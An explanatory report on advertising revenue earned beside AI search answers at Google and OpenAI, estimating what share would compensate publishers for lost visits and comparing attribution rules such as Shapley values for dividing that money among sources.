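No platform publishes how much advertisers spend on ads beside AI answers. Google reports all its search advertising revenue as one figure, and OpenAI has announced only a few round numbers for ChatGPT. We can estimate from these that Google probably takes in several billion dollars a quarter from searches with AI answers. OpenAI's last reported rate works out to about $250 million a quarter.

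### Ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview appears on an ordinary results page, which can still carry search ads. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that Google puts ads above, below and within the AI response. Google sells these ads through its existing search advertising system, so advertisers mostly pay when someone clicks.

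Search advertisers traditionally choose keywords, but nobody bids on a search as specific as "which tent will keep two people and a dog dry for a week in Scotland". Google's AI Max, released worldwide in September 2025, addresses this by matching ads to searches the advertiser never listed. AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* describes it as putting ads in places that used to have none. By April 2026, more than 30% of customers' search spending went through AI Max or Performance Max, another automated product, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

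Google was still testing ads in AI Mode in October 2025. By April 2026 the tests included Direct Offers, which let brands such as Gap and Chewy show shoppers a deal. Another format lists retailers that sell the products AI Mode has just recommended. With this format, the sources' contribution to the ad is unusually clear. If AI Mode recommends a tent based on three reviews, Google can sell the retailer's ad only because of that recommendation. The reviewers may once have earned a commission for sending readers to the same retailer. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google has now begun expanding AI Mode ads beyond the United States.

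### What searches with AI answers earn

On the October 2025 call, Schindler said that AI Overviews make money at "approximately the same rate", without specifying the comparison. This probably didn't mean that a search with an overview earns as much as the average Google search. Agarwal and Sen's figures imply that about nine in ten overviews answered informational questions. For the averages to match, those searches would have to earn nearly as much as searches by people ready to buy something, which is hard to believe.

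More likely, Google compared similar searches with and without an overview. If so, adding an overview leaves Google's income from a search about the same but cuts clicks to websites by around 40%.

Google earns less from a query in AI Mode than from one in ordinary search, and in October 2026 it gave this as one reason why its search revenue was growing more slowly (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). Growth had dropped from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Google also blamed currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. It didn't disclose how much less an AI Mode query earns, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026).

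Currency movements can't explain the slowdown in ad clicks, though. Paid clicks grew 11% over the first nine months of 2026, according to Rijo, which implies that growth fell from 12 or 13% in the first half of the year to 8% in the third quarter. Meanwhile, the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua. This is what one would expect if more searches were moving to pages with fewer or less tempting ads. But the click figure also covers other Google products, so it doesn't prove that AI Mode was responsible.

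Schindler's defense was that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning people are still exploring what to buy, and that most are searches people would not otherwise have made. But such extra searches can't reduce Google's revenue, however little they earn, so if AI Mode held revenue down, it must have replaced some ordinary searches that would have earned more. Schindler may only have meant that revenue grew less than the number of searches would suggest, in which case Google hasn't lost anything.

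The distinction between AI Overviews and AI Mode may not last. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, described them as "one seamless search experience". If overviews lead more people into AI Mode, AI answers could earn less on average even as their total revenue grows.

### How large Google's pool is

If overviews appear on 42% of searches, and those searches earn as much as the average search, those searches account for $26.6 billion of the $63.35 billion in "Search & other" revenue that Google reported for the third quarter of 2026. If they earn only a quarter of the average, because so many are informational, they account for $6.7 billion, which is still close to the revenue of the whole Google Network.

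These figures are rough because the 42% comes from a single experiment, the quarter is an assumption, and "Search & other" includes some advertising outside search. The figures also include every ad on a page with an overview, even ads above the overview that Google would have shown anyway.

Google could reasonably argue that a revenue share should cover only ads within the AI response or directly below it. Publishers could answer that an overview keeps people on the page, where they may click any of the ads. Counting all of those ads could make the shared revenue ten or more times larger. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* cites a forecast of growth in American AI search advertising from $1 billion in 2025 to $25.9 billion in 2029. The 2025 figure presumably leaves out most of the ordinary ads on pages with overviews. A publisher offered half of a platform's "AI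 advertising revenue" should ask which ads that includes.

### Google's ads in other companies' chatbots

Google also places ads in chatbots it doesn't own. It has extended AdSense for Search to the AI startups iAsk and Liner, according to The Decoder's *Google is now placing AdSense ads inside AI chatbot conversations*, which cites Bloomberg. Google began testing these ads, which appear inside the conversation, in 2024. As with other search ads, the advertiser normally pays per click.

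The publisher's share goes to the chatbot's owner, and the websites used for the answer get nothing. Google hasn't published a rate for chatbots. If Liner received the old 51% and chose to give those websites half of it, they would share about 25 cents of each advertising dollar.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. Advertisers can buy through agencies and other partners, but OpenAI's system decides which ads appear, according to the company's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*.

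EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system finds candidate ads. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the system looks for ads whose numbers are close to those of the conversation. A language model trained for this task also proposes ads based on the chat. The system then runs an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that selection depends on expected relevance and outcomes, which the system judges from signals that include the user's intent and the page the ad links to.

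The winning ad appears below the reply with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. A separate system writes the reply. Its model has no information about whether there is an ad, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land.

This separation is meant to keep advertisers from influencing the answers, but it also lets OpenAI choose an ad without knowing which websites informed the reply. To share the revenue, OpenAI would have to match its record of ads with its record of sources, and some ads would have no sources to match. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced an ad format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes it as advertising in the processing time between prompts. A user who asks for a picture of a birthday cake may see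 a grocery ad without ChatGPT having opened any web pages.

### ChatGPT's prices and revenue

OpenAI launched the ads on February 9, 2026. At first it charged advertisers about $60 per thousand views and required them to spend at least $200,000. By mid-April some advertisers were paying as little as $25 per thousand views, and OpenAI had begun to accept bids of $3 to $5 per click. The Next Web also mentions a leaked sales document from an advertising partner, dated March 27, that offered a thousand views for as little as $15.

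| Date in 2026 | Price | Reach | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | $60 CPM | United States | not reported |
| Late March | CPM offers as low as $15 | United States, over 600 advertisers | over $100 million |
| Mid-April | CPM as low as $25, CPC bids of $3 to $5 | expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand | not reported |
| August 31 | mostly CPC or outcome-based bidding | over 40 countries, tens of thousands of advertisers | $1 billion |
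| October 22 | no new figure | 89 countries | no new figure |

At $4 per click, OpenAI earns $25 per thousand views if 0.63% of views lead to a click, and the original $60 if 1.5% do. Charging per click means OpenAI bears the risk that few people click, which the advertiser bore under the original pricing. A revenue share would pass part of that risk on to publishers, who have no control over the ads.

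OpenAI's US ad pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. By the end of August the figure had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By then, most campaigns used bids per click or outcome-optimized bidding, in which advertisers aim for results such as purchases.

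ChatGPT was earning about $1 billion a year from advertising, or about $19 million a week. It had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so this came to less than two cents per user per week. If all the money had come from clicks at $4 each, about one in every 200 users would have clicked on an ad each week, assuming one click per person. Many users pay for plans without ads or live in countries that didn't have them yet, so OpenAI earned more from each person who could see ads. Google's search advertising brings in about 250 times as much in total as ChatGPT's.

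OpenAI had hoped for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026. An analyst at the research company Emarketer called that target almost impossible in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. If the annualized rate rose steadily from $100 million in late March to $1 billion at the end of August, OpenAI had collected about $240 million by then. To reach the target, it would need almost ten times that in the remaining four months.

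ChatGPT's ad load, the share of answers that carry an ad, was low in the spring. In March, fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an ad on a given day, according to SQ Magazine. Ad load must have been lower than that unless those users saw several ads each. If eligible users asked five questions a day and a fifth of them saw one ad each, 4% of answers carried an ad. At $25 per thousand ad views, that is $1 per thousand answers. OpenAI has added formats and countries since then, so ad load has probably risen, but it hasn't released a newer figure.

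### The questions advertisers pay for

Most questions don't interest advertisers. On Alphabet's October 2025 call, a Barclays analyst said about 20% of Google searches have historically been commercial. Schindler neither confirmed nor disputed the number. The Next Web reports that 25.5% of Google's AI-generated results carry ads, but it doesn't name a source. If that figure is roughly right, about three quarters of these answers bring in no advertising money.

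There seem to be no public measurements of ad load by query type. The usual categories also overlap, because an informational question can be valuable to advertisers. Someone who asks how to choose a tent for heavy rain may be about to spend $300, whereas someone who asks when the Ottoman Empire ended probably isn't about to buy anything. The searches that Agarwal and Sen classified as informational must therefore include some that attract plenty of ads.

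Display ads on a publisher's own site can be chosen to suit the reader as well as the subject of the page, so a history article can carry an ad for running shoes if the reader has been shopping for them. Advertising beside an AI answer depends more on the question. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health, politics and other sensitive topics. A newspaper whose political reporting informs thousands of ChatGPT answers therefore can't earn any advertising revenue from those answers, although it can run ads beside the same reporting on its own website.

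Suppose ChatGPT answers a thousand questions about tents and a thousand about an election. If 60% of the tent answers carry an ad, at $25 per thousand views, they bring in $15. The election answers carry no ads and bring in nothing. If OpenAI paid only the sources of answers with ads, all the money would go to the tent sites, no matter how much reporting the election answers required.

The publishers that lose the most visits may also not be the ones answering the questions advertisers value most. In the UK study, how-to guides lost far more of their Google visits than product reviews did. Retailers will pay to appear beside the kinds of questions that reviews answer. A guide to removing a wine stain might attract an ad for detergent, but a guide to writing a condolence letter is of little use to advertisers.

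Platforms are trying to sell ads beside more of these questions. Schindler told analysts that Google could build more attractive ads for searches that aren't fully commercial but have some connection to a purchase. In some countries, and depending on a user's settings, OpenAI can choose ads based on the user's wider ChatGPT activity. That could let it show a running-shoe ad beside an answer about the Ottoman Empire.

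However, more ads could put users off. The Next Web cites an Ipsos survey in which nearly two thirds of American adults said that ads in AI search make them trust the results less. Perplexity dropped advertising over concerns about trust. People on ChatGPT's free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

### The cost of producing an answer

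When a publisher shows an AdSense ad, the publisher has already paid for the article, so Google doesn't bear the cost of producing it. An AI platform pays to generate each answer, whether or not the answer carries an ad. Google hasn't disclosed what an answer costs, though its chief executive said in April 2026 that the cost of its core AI responses had fallen by more than 30% since it upgraded them to its Gemini 3 model.

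A platform might want to deduct this cost before dividing the revenue. For a thousand answers, publishers would then receive:

payment = revenue share × (advertising revenue − cost of the answers)

Suppose 200 of the thousand answers carry an ad, at $25 per thousand views, bringing in $5. If each answer costs 0.2 cents, all thousand cost $2. Publishers would then get $1.50 from a 50% share of the remainder, compared with $2.50 from a 50% share of revenue before costs. If the cost per answer falls by 30%, their share of the remainder rises to $1.80. If each answer instead costs half a cent, they get nothing. These costs are invented, but they show how a low ad load can leave little or nothing to share, since revenue from the 200 answers with ads must also cover the cost of the 800 without.

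The platform also has some discretion over what it counts as a cost. The electricity and computing time for one answer are easy to justify, but it might add part of the cost of training the model or building data centers. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, much of it for services other than search.

This matters most at OpenAI, which was projected to lose about $14 billion in 2026 and doesn't expect to make a profit until 2030. Until then, a share of its overall profit would pay publishers nothing. At Google, the division that includes Search, YouTube and subscriptions kept 45.3% of its revenue as operating profit in the first quarter of 2026, so even a share of profit could be worth a lot.

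A share of revenue before costs is simpler and would leave publishers fewer of the platform's accounts to check. The platform could allow for its costs by offering a lower percentage, as Google did when it set the AdSense for Search share below its ordinary AdSense share. In the example, 30% of revenue before costs pays publishers the same $1.50 as 50% after costs. If answers later became cheaper to produce, the platform would keep the whole saving unless the contract raised the publishers' percentage.

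## What share would replace the lost income

Whether a revenue share could make up for lost visits depends on how much income publishers lose to AI answers and how much revenue the platform earns from those answers. The break-even share is the percentage of that revenue that would equal the publishers' lost income.

Take 1,000 answers. Publishers lose L visits, each of which would have earned them v, so their loss is L × v. The platform sells a ad views at p each and collects a × p. If it passes on a share s, publishers receive s × a × p. The payment equals the loss when

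s* = (L × v) / (a × p)

Pew measured click rates of 15% without an AI Overview and 8% with one. Suppose publishers therefore lose 70 visits for every 1,000 answers, and each visit is worth 2 cents. They lose $1.40. If those 1,000 answers carry 200 ad views at $25 per thousand, the platform earns $5 and would have to share 28% of it to replace the lost income. That is less than half the share that AdSense pays.

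Informational questions might attract only 20 ad views. The platform would then earn 50 cents, and the break-even share would be 280%. Even if the platform gave publishers all of that revenue, they would still be 90 cents short.

The formula assumes that a site's income falls in proportion to its visits, which seems about right for sites that depend on ads for their income. The home improvement blog Charleston Crafted lost 70% of its traffic between March and May 2024 and 65% of its ad revenue, according to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*.

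### What a visit earns

AdSense used to report a number close to v, called *Ad session RPM*. Google defines it as average earnings per 1,000 ad sessions, where a session is a visit that can include several pages. Google announced that it would retire its session metrics from September 2025, so the usual way to get v is now to multiply page RPM by pages per visit.

Clickio's *What Is RPM?* gives approximate RPMs of $3 to $10 for news and entertainment, $10 to $25 for recipes and lifestyle, and $15 to $50 or more for finance and insurance. Clickio sells services to publishers, so its figures may be too high. Hakaru's *Blog Ad Revenue Calculator Guide* (2026) gives similar RPMs for larger blogs, at $15 to $35 through the ad manager Mediavine and $25 to $50 through its rival Raptive.

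Playwire's *State of Publisher Ad Revenue 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 billion page views in 8.8 billion sessions on the sites Playwire works with, or 3.25 pages per visit. At that rate, a news site in the middle of Clickio's range, at $6.50 per thousand page views, earns about 2.1 cents per visit. A recipe site at $17.50 earns 5.7 cents.

These values may be too high for visits from search, since someone who arrives with one question may leave after one page. At two pages per visit, the news site earns 1.3 cents. Earnings also vary by site, so a payment based on an average v would overpay some sites and greatly underpay others. In Playwire's data, publishers above the median in both pages per visit and ads per page earn 17 times as much per session as those below it in both.

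### The share for AI Overviews

In the June version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people made 0.62 clicks per search with the overview hidden and 0.37 with it shown, according to PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study*. Publishers therefore lose 250 visits per 1,000 answers, or $5.25 at 2.1 cents a visit.

We can estimate Google's revenue from the number of ad clicks and the price of each. In the experiment, Agarwal and Sen counted about 0.02 ad clicks per search with an overview, or 20 per 1,000 searches. The price has to come from another source. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a working paper by Kaiser and Schulze that used sales data from almost 1,900 online shops. In US traffic, a visitor from a Google search ad brought in $2.45 in sales and a visitor from a ChatGPT ad $0.89. Kaiser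 and Schulze calculate that at Google's rate of return, the ChatGPT click would be worth $0.26 to the advertiser. The same rate implies that a Google click cost the shops about $0.72.

Twenty clicks at 72 cents bring Google $14.40, so the break-even share is 36%. That looks affordable, but each input could change it considerably. The 0.02 is rounded and could represent anything from 15 to 25 ad clicks, which gives a share between 29% and 49%. Insurers and law firms pay far more per click than most shops, so the true average price may be higher and the share lower.

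Many of the lost visits would also have gone to sites without ads. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found display ads on 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited. This is a minimum, because they counted social networks as having no ads. If half of the lost visits would have earned ad revenue, the break-even share across all websites is about 18%. If searches that lead to recipe sites bring in the same $14.40, the break-even share for those sites is 99%, because their visits earn more.

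All of these percentages count every ad on the results page. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 results pages with an overview in March and April 2026, and only 2.16% carried a Google search ad. None of the ads were inside the overview. The queries were trending ones, mostly informational, and the browser had no history for Google to use in choosing ads, so ordinary users probably see more ads. The sample still suggests what happens when people ask questions that advertisers don't care about. If each page with ads had only one, and 6% of viewers clicked it (the rate for paid links on pages with an overview in the Seer Interactive figures that AdExchanger cites), Google would earn 93 cents per 1,000 answers, and the break-even share would be over 500%. With three ads on each of those pages, it would be nearly 190%.

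### The share for ChatGPT

Ad load is easier to observe on ChatGPT, but the companies that track it disagree widely. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* found ads on 14% of US desktop responses in May 2026 and 26% in June. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) put the figure at 13% in June, based on more than 400,000 responses, and at 6.7% for prompts about games. cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* reports 51% for the United States but also cites another tracker's figures of about 3.3% on average and 0.45% for healthcare.

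Similarweb measured a click rate of 0.50% on OpenAI's ads. At $4 per click, the middle of the range OpenAI recommended in the spring, a thousand ad views bring in $20. With ads on 26% of answers, OpenAI earns $5.20 per 1,000 answers. If those answers cost publishers the same $5.25 as Google's overviews, OpenAI would have to pay publishers slightly more than all of this ad revenue to replace their lost income.

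| Case, per 1,000 answers | Publishers' loss | Ad revenue | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, all ads on the page, news site | $5.25 | $14.40 | 36% |
| AI Overviews, all ads on the page, recipe site | $14.25 | $14.40 | 99% |
| AI Overviews, trending queries | $5.25 | $0.93 | over 500% |
| ChatGPT, ads on 26% of answers | $5.25 | $5.20 | 101% |
| ChatGPT, ads on 13% of answers | $5.25 | $2.60 | 202% |
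| ChatGPT, Emarketer forecast for 2026 | $5.25 | $2.00 | 263% |
| ChatGPT, Emarketer forecast for 2030 | $5.25 | $41.00 | 13% |

Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* reports that Emarketer expects revenue per query to rise from $0.002 in 2026 to $0.041 in 2030. If that happens, a modest share would be enough to replace publishers' lost income.

Prices could also fall. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that advertisers paid $3 to $22 per click in September, while the largest publicly known account in Kaiser and Schulze's paper paid $1.72. At Kaiser and Schulze's parity value of $0.26 per click, OpenAI would earn only 34 cents per 1,000 answers, even with ads on 26% of them. Advertisers may be paying more than the parity value because they are still experimenting. If so, today's revenue is a poor guide to what publishers could expect.

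L is the weakest input, because no experiment has measured how many visits publishers lose per ChatGPT answer. Some answers, such as a rewritten email, don't replace a visit to a website. A loss of 250 visits would mean that about two thirds of answers replaced a Google search that showed an overview, and that ChatGPT sent nobody to a website. If only one in ten answers replaced such a search, publishers would lose 37 visits, worth 78 cents, and the break-even share at OpenAI's $5.20 would be 15%. ChatGPT's ads might therefore cover the loss quite easily or fall far short of it.

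### Subscriptions, costs and displaced ads

Income from subscriptions and sales commissions also belongs in v. Suppose one search visit in 5,000 leads to a subscription that earns the publisher $100. That adds 2 cents per visit, which nearly doubles v for the news site and raises its break-even share for AI Overviews from 36% to about 71%.

For some subjects, lost subscriptions and sales may matter more than lost ad revenue. Xu and colleagues found display ads on fewer than 30% of the cited pages about health, law and government, or travel, and note that many good sites in these fields depend on subscriptions, paywalls or direct sales. Publishers also lose information about what their readers look at, which they use to choose topics and sell ads. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan expect this information to shift to the search platforms, along with advertising revenue and bargaining power. A reasonable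 price for the information is hard to determine.

If the platform deducts the cost of its answers, C per 1,000, before it shares anything, the formula becomes

s* = (L × v) / (a × p − C)

In the illustrative example, a cost of $2 raises the break-even share from 28% to 47%. For ChatGPT, deducting computing costs currently leaves no ad revenue to share. Kaiser and Schulze put its ad revenue at about $1 per free user a year and the computing cost of serving that user at about $5. Ad revenue has since grown quickly, reaching an annualized $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is still only about $3 for each of the billion weekly users OpenAI reported in August, and it reflects a holiday peak. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 per free user, which would leave most of that revenue to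 share if costs stay near $5.

Displaced ads raise a harder problem. Google sold ads on search results long before it added overviews, and it could argue that publishers should share only the additional money that overviews bring in. If n is the fraction of the ad revenue that is new, the break-even share is

s* = (L × v) / (n × a × p)

If n is one half, the 36% becomes 73%. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, n was close to zero, because people clicked on ads about 0.02 times per search whether or not they saw the overview. By their figures, a share of the additional revenue would pay publishers nothing for 250 lost visits, although with so few ad clicks they could easily have missed a small effect.

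Google would also have earned about $14.40 in ad revenue from these searches without the overviews. Paying publishers $5.25 would therefore leave Google worse off than if it had never shown the overviews, unless the overviews bring another benefit, such as keeping people from switching to ChatGPT. Publishers could reply that Google should face this cost when it decides whether to show an overview.

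On ChatGPT, most ad revenue is new to OpenAI, but the ads may take some of the clicks that ChatGPT still sends to other sites. Kaiser and Schulze estimated that ChatGPT's unpaid referrals to shops fell by 6 to 8% after ads arrived in a country, compared with EU countries that didn't have the ads yet. If the same happens to publishers, showing more ads would increase both the money available to share with them and the loss it has to cover.

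### Paying per answer or from a pool

A platform could share the revenue from each answer with that answer's sources, or it could put the publishers' share of all its ad revenue into a common pool and divide it among them according to some measure of use. Paying per answer is closer to AdSense. Under that method, a site earns more when advertisers value the questions it helps to answer, and the platform can show which ad each payment came from.

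Pooling ad revenue across answers helps when some answers earn far less than publishers lose on them. If 1,000 answers get 200 ad views, as in the illustrative example, and another 1,000 get 20, the platform earns $5.50 in total and publishers lose $2.80, or $1.40 on each group. A 51% share would replace the whole loss if the pool paid $1.40 for each group. If the same 51% were paid per answer, the first group's sources would get $2.55 and the second group's about 26 cents.

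However, the pool takes $1.15 from the sites whose answers attracted the ads. Those sites would earn more from a separate deal, and if they leave, much less revenue remains for the other sites. A site in the pool also can't tell from its payments whether advertisers value its work. A platform could compromise by paying half of the publishers' money per answer and pooling the rest.

Google already pays some publishers in a small pilot that doesn't base payments on ads. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports that the payments depend on how much the publishers' content contributes to AI answers. Participants find the payments uneven and hard to predict, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*. If the payments were based on ads, publishers could at least compare them with the number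 of ads and their prices.

Pools can also draw on money other than advertising. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), which proposes a method for dividing payments among an answer's sources, mentions subscription fees as well as a fraction of ad revenue. Sharing subscription fees would let sources earn something from subscribers who never see ads. The paper also suggests giving sources the ad slot itself, so that a site responsible for 60% of an answer might get its ad shown 60% of the time.

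Neither approach necessarily pays for pages that rarely appear in an answer. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, argues that AI companies should also pay for the library behind the answers. A newspaper's archive might help with an obscure question only once a year, but the service can't answer that question unless someone has kept the archive online. A fixed access fee would help pay for that upkeep, but it would be even less closely tied to ad revenue.

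### Estimates of the total owed

The best-known estimate of what platforms owe publishers predates AI Overviews. *Paying for News*, a Columbia University study from November 2023, concluded that Google and Meta should pay American news publishers $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion a year, including $10 billion to $12 billion from Google.

WAN-IFRA's *Paying for news* (2023) starts with Google's US search advertising revenue in 2022, about $56 billion. It assumes that half of searches were for information and that 70% of those used news publishers' content. It awards publishers half of the resulting $20 billion or so, which is 17.5% of search revenue. The same percentage of the $102.9 billion that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite for all US search advertising in 2024 is $18 billion, though that total includes Google's competitors.

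The result depends heavily on what counts as using news. Google told Semafor that less than 2% of searches are related to news (*Publishers should seek billions from Google, study argues*). Replacing the study's 35% with 2% reduces Google's bill to about $560 million. The researchers replied in Poynter (2024) that Google hadn't defined a news query or released data to support its figure. Someone looking for pension advice may well use a newspaper's article without making what Google would call a news query, so the two sides may be counting different things.

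The study also assumes that information searches earn as much as other searches. If they earn a quarter of the average, Google would owe about $2.5 billion. The 50% split, which the researchers based on existing agreements, is generous compared with what platforms have paid in Australia. MediaPost's *Banking on Billions* puts payments under that country's bargaining law at about US$140 million a year. The United States has around 13 times as many people, so a similar payment per person would come to $1.8 billion a year.

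According to CJR, the researchers also did not subtract the value of the visits Google sends, which they considered difficult to estimate reliably. Google says it sends news sites 24 billion visits a month. At 2.1 cents each, those visits would be worth about $6 billion a year, although they come from all over the world and many would earn less.

*Paying for News* divides the revenue that news helps Google earn, so Google would owe money even to a publisher that had lost no visits. The break-even share, by contrast, is the share that would replace a publisher's lost income. For AI Overviews, that loss may be a firmer basis for payment. The Sling, a site about competition policy, argues that the harm is unusually easy to work with because it has a clear mechanism and a measurable effect.

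If searches with overviews earn Google $6.7 billion a quarter, the lower of the two estimates above, a 36% share would be roughly $2.4 billion a quarter, or nearly $10 billion a year, for websites of every kind worldwide. The total would be about half that if only half of the lost visits would have earned ad money. It would be lower still because advertising pays less in many other countries. Clickio, for example, puts RPMs at $1 to $5 in Brazil, India, Mexico and Poland.

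AI companies have so far agreed to pay publishers much less in licensing fees. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Digital Content Next, 2026) lists an estimated $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp, about $20 million a year from Amazon to the New York Times and at least $16 million a year from OpenAI to People Inc. Together, these come to about $86 million a year, less than 1% of $10 billion.

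## Dividing one answer's revenue among its sources

A platform that shared the advertising revenue from AI answers would need a rule for dividing each answer's money among its sources, whereas AdSense needs no attribution. The same page can earn nothing under one rule and most of the money under another.

Suppose someone asks which tent to take to Scotland and the search retrieves three pages. Sources A and B both report that a certain tent stays dry in heavy rain. Source C gives its weight and price. An answer written from A, from B or from both scores 6 out of 10 for usefulness, and adding C raises the score by 4. The publishers' share of the ad revenue from this answer is 5 cents, a high figure given that ChatGPT's ads brought in only about half a cent per answer in the earlier estimate.

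### Four ways to split five cents

The simplest rule is an equal split among the cited pages. If P is the publishers' money and n is the number of pages cited, then

payment to each page = P / n

and A, B and C get 1.67 cents each. The platform needs only the list of citations, but that list leaves out much of what the model read. Pachal cites research by the marketing company AirOps, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves makes it into its answers. The other pages can still matter. In an Ahrefs study that Pachal also cites, ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit to understand topics and rarely credited it.

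A second rule pays by the amount of text used. If tᵢ is the amount of text from source i, then

payment to i = P × tᵢ / (sum of t over all sources)

*Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) proposes a version of this based on a log of every request for a creator's material. Each request counts in proportion to the bytes delivered, with a higher weight for fetching an article than for checking that it is authentic. Creators can look up their own entries in the log, but they would also need everyone else's total to check their percentage. The drawback is that longer pages earn more. If A delivers 6,000 bytes and B and C deliver 2,000 each, A gets 3 cents and the others get 1 cent each, even though B contains the same finding as A in a third of the space.

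Leave-one-out looks at what the answer would lose without each source. If v is the value of an answer written from a given set of sources, then

score of i = v(all sources) − v(all sources except i)

A scores 0 because the model can still use B without it, and B scores 0 for the same reason. C scores 4. At half a cent per point, C gets 2 cents and nobody gets the other 3. If the platform scales the scores up to use the whole pool, C gets all 5 cents. But A and B do have value, because removing both would lower the answer's score from 10 points to 4.

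The Shapley value avoids this by adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds:

score of i = average over all orders of [v(sources before i, plus i) − v(sources before i)]

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
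| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A and B therefore get 1.5 cents each and C gets 2 cents.

| Payment in cents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Bytes delivered | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, half a cent per point | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953. It is the only one with four properties that most people would want: it distributes the whole value, pays interchangeable sources the same, pays nothing to a source that never adds anything, and lets a source's scores be added across answers. The last property is convenient for a platform that pays monthly.

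The Shapley value measures how useful a page is to the answer, not what it cost to produce. If A's owner spent a week testing tents in the rain and B's owner rewrote the result in ten minutes, they each get 1.5 cents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) acknowledge in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that another notion of fairness could account for the cost of creating the content.

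### What a copy earns

If A's owner publishes a copy of the page on a second website and the search retrieves that too, three pages can supply the same 6 points. Each comes first among the three in a third of the orders, so each gets 2 points. A's owner has two of these pages and rises from 3 points to 4, or from 1.5 cents to 2. B falls from 1.5 cents to 1. C still gets 2 cents, and the answer is no better than before.

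More copies bring in more money, although each adds less than the last. With k pages against B's one, the owner gets 6 × k / (k + 1) points, so nine pages earn 5.4 of the 6. An equal split is even easier to exploit. One copy raises the owner's payment from 1.67 cents to 2.5, and both B and C lose money. Copying earns nothing extra under leave-one-out, but only because that method already pays A nothing.

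Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that the Shapley value penalizes redundancy, because each page earns less when many pages carry the same information. That penalty applies to each page, but not to an owner who has several of them. Treating each owner as a single contributor would fix this and put A's owner back at 3 points. But the platform would have to know who owns every website, and an owner who copies pages for money has a strong incentive to hide that.

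### The cost of an exact calculation

Three sources have only seven combinations, but n sources have 2ⁿ − 1, and the platform has to write and score a new answer for each. Six sources require 63 answers, eight require 255, and twenty require over a million.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan did the full calculation for Amazon product reviews. They picked 24 products, wrote two questions about each and retrieved the eight most relevant reviews per question. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and scored each from 0 to 10 on how well it covered the key information. For a question about the quality of a wireless controller, the eight reviews got 9 points in total. The highest-scoring review, which compared the controller with other versions, got 1.83 points, and one that was mostly about shipping and gifts got 0.17. If 5 cents were divided in proportion to the points, these two reviews would get about 1 cent and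 0.09 cents, compared with 0.63 cents each under an equal split.

Across all the questions, equal payments differed from the Shapley payments by more than 150% on average. Payments proportional to each review's search relevance score, which also take little computation, differed by more than 30%. The first figure is so large partly because percentage errors are huge for small contributors. For the controller, the average error is about 112%, and the shipping review alone accounts for more than half of it. Treating these differences as errors assumes that the Shapley value is the right answer.

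Ye and Yoganarasimhan's method, Cluster Shapley, reduces the computation by grouping similar documents. It turns each document into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and puts documents with similar embeddings into one cluster. It then calculates Shapley values for the clusters and divides each cluster's value equally among its members. In the tent example, A and B form one cluster and C another, so there are three combinations instead of seven, and the result is still 3, 3 and 4. Smaller clusters make the result more accurate but require more computation. The method does not address copying, since a copy of A would join A's cluster and receive an equal share of its value.

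### How MaxShapley works

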